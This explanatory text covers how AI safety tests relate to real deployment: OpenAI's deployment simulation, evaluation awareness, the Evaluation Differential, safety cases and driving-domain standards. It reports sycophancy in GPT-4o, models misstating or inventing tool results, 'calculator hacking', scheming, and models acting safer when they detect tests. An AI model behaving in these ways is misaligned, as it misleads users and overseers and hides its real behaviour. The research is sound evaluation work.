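On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before release.

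The launch tests generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it.

The A/B test had nearly perfect conditions, with real people having their own conversations in the real app, but its measure was weak. It relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which people often give to replies that agree with them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the test and the training had the same flaw. In the earlier notation for a score, $c$ and $x$ were right but $g$ was wrong.

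The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory, that had each looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

### Replaying real conversations before release

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which tries to forecast a new model's failures by replaying old conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a short account, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. It has five steps:

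1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, using fixed graders. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

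The tester doesn't have to guess which languages, lengths or phrasings matter, because the sample contains them in roughly the proportions users produce. The third step may reveal a failure that no grader checks for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. The fifth step shows whether the forecast was accurate, which developers rarely check for ordinary safety tests.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4 and, retrospectively, to three earlier models in the GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about having finished a task.

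### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's system cards use a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

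Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were about extremism. None of its prompts produced an extremist reply from any model, so its score stayed at zero while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. When small changes are included, the advantage shrinks to 20 correct out of 27, compared with 16 out of 27.

The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some of these behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the common ones high and the rare ones low will score well. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

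Williams and colleagues preregistered a test of this comparison, and the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66, with 0.05 or less counting as a clear gain). It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. But a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least that factor for those behaviours, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

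| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the kind of warning a developer would want, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. But the forecast for fabricated facts was so inaccurate that it slightly more than cancelled out the first row's gain in the overall score.

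The forecast error was largest, as a ratio, for calculator hacking, in which the model does sums with its browser tool but acts as if it had run a web search. This occurred 21 times as often as forecast, whereas reusing the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. The method was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later simulated that release.

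The timing also weakens the result a little. The researchers filed forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the replay software and filed new ones on 20 April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts therefore weren't made entirely before release. The original forecasts did not significantly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13), while the new ones narrowly did (p = 0.047). The second p-value reflects corrections to two errors in the comparison figures, which the researchers made after seeing the outcomes.

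### Why the replay caused the largest errors

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay software differs from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed it on its own conversations. Let $P$ be the real rate, $R$ the rate in this second replay, and $F$ the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2. Then

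$$\frac{P}{F} = \frac{P}{R}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

The model and the source of the conversations are the same in $P$ and $R$, so the first factor measures the effect of the replay environment. The second factor measures the effect of using older conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

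Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search or file read may return a different result than it did in the original conversation. Browser misuse is probably sensitive to such differences.

The pharmacy chain from the earlier examples could use the same check before switching models. It would replay its own chats with its current model and compare the failure rate with the rate in the original chats. If the order look-up now returned "delivered" for every old order, the two rates might differ even though the model and the customers' messages were the same. The chain should correct the look-up results in the replay before trusting a replay with the new model.

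Testing an unreleased agent with live tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, drawn from those for which they had the full state of the code. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

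GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated endings and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. But a judge could easily overlook a difference that still affects how an agent behaves, so better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 itself, which gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

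### Conversations that the sample leaves out

The main study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions are also evaluation conditions. The pharmacy's assistant runs through an API and has its own system prompt, so the sample contains no conversations like those its customers have with it. Even if a customer used ChatGPT instead, the study would exclude a conversation with an attached photo of a prescription.

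Each replay also covers only one reply, although the researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns in early experiments. The mix of conversations can change too, for example when a new tool attracts new uses.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing none. Developers can still write tests for such a failure once it has happened. OpenAI did this after pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks, and found that doing better on such tests led to safer behaviour in use.

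A small company has fewer chats to replay. If the pharmacy replays 10,000, a failure as common as calculator hacking was in GPT-5.4 would appear three or four times on average. That might be enough to notice the problem, but not to estimate its rate well.

Outside researchers don't have the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a rough comparison, but the check used only OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

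### Being tested as a condition

Even when a test matches real use in language, tools and system prompt, the model may recognize that it's being tested. Researchers check for this evaluation awareness by asking a model to classify conversations as tests or real use, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal calculations. These methods can produce very different results, as they did for GPT-5.2.

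| Source of the conversation | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
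| AIME (maths competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

For the first column, Williams and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabeled as tests were mostly homework or users trying out the model.

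The other two columns come from the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while doing the tasks, without being asked about tests. The coding and maths tests were almost always recognisable, yet the reasoning contained no mention of being in an alignment test. The 26.8% in the second column comes almost entirely from one set of scenarios about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%; in several other tests in the same group, the rate was zero.

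A model may also be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity and another tries to reconstruct it from the description, so training favours informative descriptions. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real claude.ai conversations whose users had opted in to training. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and Anthropic looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements.

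Open models show a similar mismatch. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real conversations using the internal states of each of the six models they studied. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no written sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies would. That signal may partly reflect differences in style between the two sets of prompts, so it doesn't establish that a model treats a prompt as a test.

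Making tests more realistic helps, but newer models may be better at spotting imitations. The UK AI Security Institute gave models one sample of real deployment data and one synthetic copy, and Anthropic published the results in the Opus 5 card. Opus 5 picked the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7. Without being asked, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs of the institute's main evaluation.

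### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments make models more aware that they are being tested and measure the effect. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) inserted a statement that the model was being evaluated into the reasoning of 17 open models. The share of safe replies rose by 33 percentage points on average, and from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a sentence telling models that the prompt was designed to test their behaviour greatly reduced the bias the researchers were measuring.

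Both results show that a strong hint can change a score. They are weaker evidence about ordinary tests, where the model isn't told it is being tested. Most models in *Value Leakage* showed little awareness of being tested without the added sentence, and Fan and colleagues used requests with a role-play jailbreak, which ordinary users don't send. The inserted words may also have worked as an instruction to be careful.

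A more informative approach is to reduce a model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. We would expect this result if awareness had been making the model look safer, although suppressing those features could also have had other effects.

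The effect doesn't always go that way. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that changing a model's test awareness internally affects safety behaviour differently from model to model. The kind of test a model infers also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that they were testing its ability than when it reasoned that they were testing its safety. Test awareness could therefore make that model look more dangerous than it is.

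One can also reasonably argue that a model's awareness of being tested usually has little effect on a test's conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is different from acting on it, and cites earlier work in which only 5 of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than 1%. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* reports that a 22-point effect, which its author had attributed to a model's stated awareness, disappeared in a pre-registered replication. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most open models almost never mentioned being tested, even in scenarios designed to tempt them into harmful actions.

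Simple arithmetic supports this reading when few replies show awareness. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of its replies, and recognition lowers the chance of a harmful reply in those cases by $d$. If the measured rate is $m$, the rate without recognition would be

$$f = m + ad$$

If the measured rate of harm is 4%, and the model recognises the test in 16% of replies, which lowers the rate in those replies by 5 percentage points, then the corrected rate is 4.8%. Few decisions would depend on that difference. But if all the replies in which the model recognised the test would otherwise have been harmful, the rate could be as high as 20%. This is a real possibility because the most tempting scenarios are often the most artificial. The share $a$ is also uncertain, because different ways of measuring it give very different results.

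A model's awareness that it may be in a test doesn't always distort the results. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. A task that looks suspicious in a test will also look suspicious when real users bring it, so the model should behave similarly. For example, a real pharmacy customer who asks for the maximum dose of paracetamol "for a quiz" may well sound like a tester. But a fake order number that no real shop would use can distort the test, because customers' orders won't contain it.

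The pharmacy can check for this kind of distortion by running the same questions in three versions: as the tester wrote them, rewritten to resemble real customer messages with realistic order data, and with an added sentence saying this is a test. Similar failure rates in all three would suggest that the model's awareness of being tested isn't affecting the result much. If only the added sentence lowers the rate, the model may just be following a hint. If the realistic version fails more often than the original, the pharmacy should use the realistic version to estimate its failure rate, and check that estimate against real chats after launch.

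## Working out what a result supports when conditions differ

A test rarely covers every condition in a deployment, but its results can still limit how often the deployment is likely to fail. The simplest method is to weight each result by how common its condition is in use. If condition $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of use and the model fails in a share $f_k$ of chats under that condition, the rate in use is

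$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier examples has tested three of the four kinds of chat its assistant will handle, and counts any chat with a harmful reply as a failure.

| Kind of chat | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Long English | 20% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Short Spanish | 20% | 1% | 0.20 |
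| Long Spanish | 10% | Unknown | 0 to 10 |

The tested chats contribute 0.85 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the overall rate is between 0.85%, if none of the long Spanish chats fail, and 10.85%, if all of them do. Dropping the last row and dividing 0.85 by 0.9 gives 0.94%, which assumes that long Spanish chats fail as often as the average of the others. That is optimistic when longer chats and Spanish chats both fail more often than short English ones.

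### Narrowing the range

Statisticians call this partial identification. The data determine the outer limits, and each extra assumption narrows them. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use it to bound a classifier's error in a setting for which they have no data. The pharmacy needs an assumption about how length and language combine.

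| Assumption about long Spanish chats | Their failure rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length adds as many points as in English | 2.5% | 1.10% |
| Length multiplies the rate by as much as in English | 4% | 1.25% |
| At most one in ten fails | 0–10% | 0.85–1.85% |
| None | 0–100% | 0.85–10.85% |

The existing results can't show which assumption is right, because a failure may appear only when a chat is both long and in Spanish. The chain has to run some long Spanish chats, but it doesn't need many. If 29 chats passed without a failure, that would be enough to support the "one in ten" assumption at the usual 95% level. If the chain ran 200 and 8 failed, the 95% interval for those chats would be about 2% to 8%, and the overall range would shrink to 1.05–1.65%. (The true range would be a little wider, because the other three rates are also estimates.)

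Reweighting works under two conditions, which *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) states formally. First, every kind of case in the deployment must have some chance of appearing in the test data. Second, each kind must produce the same results in both places. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) relies on both conditions. The long Spanish chats violate the first condition, which is easy to notice. It is harder to notice when cases in the same row produce different results in the test and the deployment, which violates the second.

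For example, the test of short English chats may have included too few dosage questions, which had a much higher failure rate than others in an earlier example. If the real failure rate for that row were 1.84%, as in that example, instead of 0.5%, the tested chats would contribute 1.52 points instead of 0.85. The chain can check for this by splitting the row by subject. If the rates differ between subjects, the chain should add subject as a condition in the sum, although each row will then have fewer test items.

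Some differences between test and use don't show up in the model's replies. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial in which people used language models to identify a medical condition. The models were right 95% of the time on single prompts written by doctors, 83% on single prompts written by patients and 64% in conversations of several turns. When real users had to decide on the answer themselves, they were right only 34% of the time. A pharmacy could find the first two drops by testing with its own chats. To find the last one, it would have to study its customers, because that drop depends on what people do with the advice. The sizes of the first two drops, 12 and 19 points, depend on the order in which the researchers changed the conditions. Changing the number of turns first might have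 divided the same 31 points differently.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in test-like contexts ($P_T$) and in contexts that resemble deployment ($P_D$):

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

The tasks and scoring have to be the same in both contexts, where "context" means whatever surrounds the task, including the system prompt, the scaffold and cues such as exam-style formatting. For a harmful behaviour, a negative differential means the model behaves worse in use than in the test. The definition covers differences from any cause, so it applies even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

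An average score can't reveal this gap. Suppose half of a test's contexts are test-like and half are deployment-like. Model A shows the behaviour every time in the test-like half and never in the other, while Model B shows it half the time in both. Both models score 50%, but the gap is 100 percentage points for A and zero for B. More runs won't help, because the two averages are equal. Adding realistic chats to a test therefore reveals the gap only if the tester reports their results separately. Most safety tests contain no deployment-like contexts, so even a breakdown of their scores wouldn't measure $P_D$.

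The paper sorts claims into four classes, according to what a gap does to them.

| Class | Typical claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The model can do this | The claim, for the conditions tested |
| ED-degraded | The model does this 3% of the time | A direction or rough range for use, without the exact figure |
| ED-inverted | The model does this less than 10% of the time | A claim about the test only, since the rate in use is above the limit |
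| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | A weakened claim, until someone finds better evidence |

An invented example in the paper shows how a claim becomes inverted. A test finds scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developer doesn't want, in 5% of runs. The developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 points, then

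$$P_D = P_T - ED = 5\% - (-20\%) = 25\%$$

With a measured rate of 5%, any differential below −5 points would mean the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in deployment.

The −20 is hard to estimate. Vishwarupe and colleagues apply their classes to three published incidents, but nobody had measured the behaviour in matching deployment-like contexts for any of them, so the labels are partly guesswork. They call a claim about destructive actions while coding a "candidate" for inversion because Claude's internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 16% of cases. They choose "undetermined" for an ordinary coding benchmark where the figure was 26%. A model may have more reason to hide destructive actions than coding ability, but neither figure shows that its behaviour changed, so "undetermined" seems the safer label for both.

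They also offer a normalised version, which divides the differential by the typical spread of the scores so that people can compare different behaviours. This version can make rare harms look trivial. If harmful replies rose from 0.1% in a test to 1% in use, there would be ten times as many, but the normalised gap would be only about 0.12, and statisticians conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect. The paper sensibly treats the plain difference as the main figure for policy.

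When a model behaves differently on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recommends checking that the difference is larger than the effect of ordinary rewording, and adding a neutral version of each prompt. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when the prompt looks like a test and 25% when it looks like real use. If the rate on neutral prompts is 24%, the test wording is probably suppressing the misbehaviour, but if it is 6%, the real-use wording is probably causing it.

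### Choosing contexts to represent deployment

The differential depends heavily on which contexts represent deployment. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.1's rate of harmful replies fell from 5.33% with no system prompt to 0.47% with the claude.ai prompt. If claude.ai represents deployment, the differential is +4.86 points, and the test without a system prompt overstates the deployed model's rate of harmful replies. The differential is zero for an API customer who also uses no system prompt, and could be negative for one whose system prompt is careless. A developer that looked only at its own app would get the most favorable of these results.

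Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone chooses the contexts, an audit may just approve what the developer already planned to do. They recommend trying several plausible sets of contexts, disclosing how much of the original test the auditor repeated in them, and involving independent auditors or the organisations that will use the model. The pharmacy can build realistic contexts from its own chat logs, but a developer with thousands of customers will have to choose whose deployments to represent.

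Sometimes nobody can build suitable contexts, because the auditor lacks access or money or because the task exists only as a test, as with a competitive benchmark. The claim is then undetermined, and the auditor should say what evidence would settle it. This is a reasonable default, but it gives developers an incentive not to try building realistic contexts, since "undetermined" sounds better than "inverted". Buyers should therefore treat an undetermined claim as one that hasn't been shown to hold.

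The buyer still has to decide what to do. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, list options for cases where the tested and deployed systems differ materially:

- explain, by a specific mechanism, why the result should carry over
- retest the parts that changed
- limit the claim to the system tested
- treat the result as unsupported for the new product.

If the test left out some users, the suggested options are to narrow the product's intended use, add controls and monitoring, collect more evidence or postpone the decision. The pharmacy could narrow the intended use by handing Spanish chats to a pharmacist before they get long.

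### When a test counts as a worst case

A measured failure rate is an upper limit on the rate in use if the test conditions cause failures at least as often as any conditions in use. The tester then doesn't need to know how common each condition is. Fable 5.1's 5.33% may be an upper limit for similar requests, because most system prompts and filters are meant to reduce harmful replies. But a system prompt like Grok's in 2025 can increase them, so testers need to check whether each deployment's conditions raise or lower the rate.

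Whether a test is a worst case needs checking for each behaviour. Fable 5.1 wrongly refused legitimate requests only when it had the claude.ai prompt, so a bare test without that prompt is close to a best case for wrongful refusals, even though it is close to a worst case for harmful replies. Switching off filters also doesn't make up for leaving out long conversations.

Testers often assume, without saying so, that a test result is an upper limit on risk in deployment, according to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026). The assumption fails if a dangerous condition is rare in the test but common in deployment. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, then sold to someone in a snowy region.

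Suppose a condition occurs in 10% of a pharmacy assistant's real chats but in only 1 in 1,000 test items, and the assistant fails 40% of the time under that condition and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The expected failure rate is 0.54% on the test but 4.45% in real chats. A test of 500 random items has a 61% chance of not including the condition. Srivastava proves that no estimate based only on such a sample can be reliably accurate for every possible model. The proof concerns conditions that the tester can't identify. If the pharmacy knows which chats are risky, it can test more of them.

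A limit on the failure rate also does not limit how bad the worst reply can be. Jones and colleagues point out that a test can miss failures even when its conditions match the deployment exactly, because the deployment handles far more queries than the test does.

Testers sometimes try to create a worst case by provoking failures on purpose, which is called red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that passing such a test is good evidence only if an unsafe model would have been much more likely to fail it than an acceptable one. Suppose red-teamers succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Resisting them then multiplies a model's odds of being acceptable by nine. If they also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the odds improve by a factor of only 1.5, so a very harsh test can be less informative than a milder one.

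Cautious assumptions can also go too far. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests using them to deal with uncertainty, but warns that overdoing it risks "crying wolf". The pharmacy's 10.85% is a valid upper limit for the rate, but a poor reason to cancel the launch when 200 more chats could lower the limit to about 1.65%.

### Conditions inside a safety case

A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. They quote a British defence standard that defines a safety case as covering "a given application in a given operating environment", so the operating conditions are part of the claim.

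Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements, shown here with a simple argument for the pharmacy.

| Element | What it contains | The pharmacy's version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Fewer than 2% of chats contain a harmful reply |
| Context | Information that defines or limits the claim | English and Spanish chats, one model snapshot, order look-up as the only tool |
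| Strategy | How smaller claims support the goal | Weight each kind of chat by its share of use |
| Assumption | A statement accepted without evidence | Long Spanish chats will stay at 10% of use |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Test results for all four kinds of chat |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why the chain chose a limit of 2% |

Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the claim they are attached to. A phrase such as "English and Spanish chats" could mean that the claim covers only those chats, or that customers will write only in those languages. A Portuguese chat is outside the claim on the first reading, but on the second it shows that one of the argument's assumptions is false. The wording should therefore make clear which meaning is intended.

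Limiting the context doesn't remove the risk outside it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats an assumption as part of a contract, in which a property holds with a stated probability if the environment satisfies the assumption. If the chain can guarantee that 99% of chats are safe when its assumptions hold, but they hold for only 90% of chats, it can guarantee only that at least 89.1% of all chats are safe. The guarantee doesn't cover the 10% of chats outside the assumptions, which are like the untested row in the pharmacy's table.

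A developer could fill a gap in its argument by adding "English results also hold in Spanish" as an assumption, and the diagram would look complete even if the assumption were false. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt AI development if the developers can't. They think many of these assumptions can't be justified yet. Halting development would be disproportionate for a pharmacy assistant, whose owner can restrict its use instead, but asking for a justification is still reasonable. Some developers don't even list their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for acknowledging that safety cases need many assumptions without stating them.

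### When an assumption or context turns out to be wrong

Feakins and colleagues complain that work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a model, while engineers in other industries maintain the safety argument for as long as the system exists. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* explains how to do this. When someone challenges an assumption or a piece of context, the engineer marks it on a diagram of the argument and follows the links to every claim that depends on it. This deliberately overestimates the effect of the challenge, so the engineer then decides which claims are actually affected. The engineer can repair the argument by weakening the claim, restricting the context or finding new evidence, but must then check whether the repair has damaged any other part of the argument.

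A margin between a result and its limit can make repairs unnecessary. Suppose long Spanish chats are assumed to make up 10% of use and fail 4% of the time, so the pharmacy's overall failure rate is 1.25%, against a limit of 2%. If these chats replaced short English ones, they would have to reach about 31% of use before the overall rate passed 2%. The 10% assumption could be quite wrong without making the main claim false. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone.

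Independent evidence can also support a claim when one source turns out to be flawed. In one example, a nuclear reactor's control system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest measured response was 2.4 seconds. If engineers later find a flaw in the analysis software, the measurements still support the claim, though the argument is weaker until they redo the analysis.

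A change of context can weaken the results more. If the pharmacy gives its assistant a refund tool, all four test results come from a version without that tool, so a margin calculated from them is not much help. The chain could keep the tool for staff only, or retest the assistant with it. A retest should check the payment records because an agent's statement that it issued a refund doesn't prove that it did, as Palia and colleagues note.

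Teams that write AI safety cases also list possible objections, called defeaters, in advance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes defeaters as reasons why the evidence may not support a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that if a defeater is valid, the team has to change the argument or the system. The main claim lacks support until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

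Tools, scaffolding, memory and accumulated context might give a model an ability to act stealthily that it lacked when tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists this possibility as an open defeater and rates it "high". It doesn't necessarily defeat the paper's case, which also relies on oversight and other safeguards. But it would be much more serious for a developer whose only argument was that the bare model had failed a test of stealth.

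## How automated driving states its operating conditions

A safety case needs a precise account of where and when a system will operate. Engineers of automated driving call this account the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the ODD in its standard J3016 as the conditions in which a particular driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". The definition in the 2021 edition, as quoted by ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, gives examples that include weather, location, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

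The car industry developed the idea of an operational design domain, as Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues note in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). Aircraft designers already had a similar concept, the flight envelope, which specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft has to work.

J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. A Level 3 car drives itself within its ODD but can alert a person to take over. A Level 4 car also drives itself within its ODD, but doesn't need a person to be ready to take over. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

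### Roads, weather and other traffic

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard for describing ODDs, sorts operating conditions into three groups. It builds on PAS 1883, an earlier British list of attributes.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, lanes, signs, surface, junctions, temporary structures such as roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, connectivity |
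| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself |

Scenery means anything that stays in one place, so a traffic light is scenery even though it changes colour.

The ISO vocabulary entry for *operational design domain* (ODD) gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The table below expands this traffic-jam feature's conditions into a fuller ODD, using invented numbers.

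| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Freeways with access only by ramps | City streets, roads with crossings |
| Lane markings | Camera detects both lines | Either line missing for over 2 seconds |
| Roadworks | None | Any cones, closures or temporary lanes |
| Rain | Up to 2 mm an hour | More than 2 mm an hour |
| Visibility | At least 200 metres | Less than 200 metres |
| Other road users | Cars, trucks, motorcycles | Pedestrians, cyclists |
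| Own speed | Up to 60 km/h | Above 60 km/h |

ISO's format also allows conditional statements. For example, the maker could lower the top speed to 40 km/h whenever rain exceeds 1 mm an hour. The ODD is then smaller than the table suggests, because the vehicle may drive at 60 km/h or in 2 mm of rain an hour, but not both at once.

### From declaring the domain to leaving it

The developer normally declares the ODD, though a customer can write one too. ISO gives the example of a city council that specifies the conditions in which it wants a transport service to run.

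Testers then derive scenarios from the ODD. The ODD describes the setting, and a scenario adds what the road users in it do, such as a motorcycle cutting in front of the car in light rain. Some scenarios should lie well inside the ODD, some at its boundary and some outside it. For the traffic-jam feature, a test with roadworks would check that it does not switch on. ISO also requires comparing the full set of scenarios with the ODD to find parts of the ODD that no test covers.

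Before deployment, the developer compares the ODD with the places where people will use the vehicle, which ISO calls the target operational domain. Suppose in one city, rain exceeds the limit during 6% of freeway driving hours and roadworks are present during 5%. The feature would then be unavailable for between 6% and 11% of those hours, depending on how much the two overlap. The developer can accept that, improve the feature, or sell it in a place with less rain.

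While driving, an automated vehicle has to check whether it is still inside its operational design domain (ODD). Guidance from the University of York treats this as a separate requirement from driving safely within the ODD. Each limit of the ODD needs its own source of information, such as a map for the road type and a camera for the lane markings.

When the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, it either hands control to a person or carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping on the shoulder. A handover takes time, so the vehicle has to detect the boundary early. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres in that time, so the traffic-jam feature has to detect roadworks at least that far ahead.

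ISO 34503 standardises how to describe an operational design domain (ODD) but excludes test procedures for the attributes and requirements for monitoring them. A maker could therefore follow the standard closely and still build a car that can't detect when it has left its ODD.

### Why the limits have to be measurable

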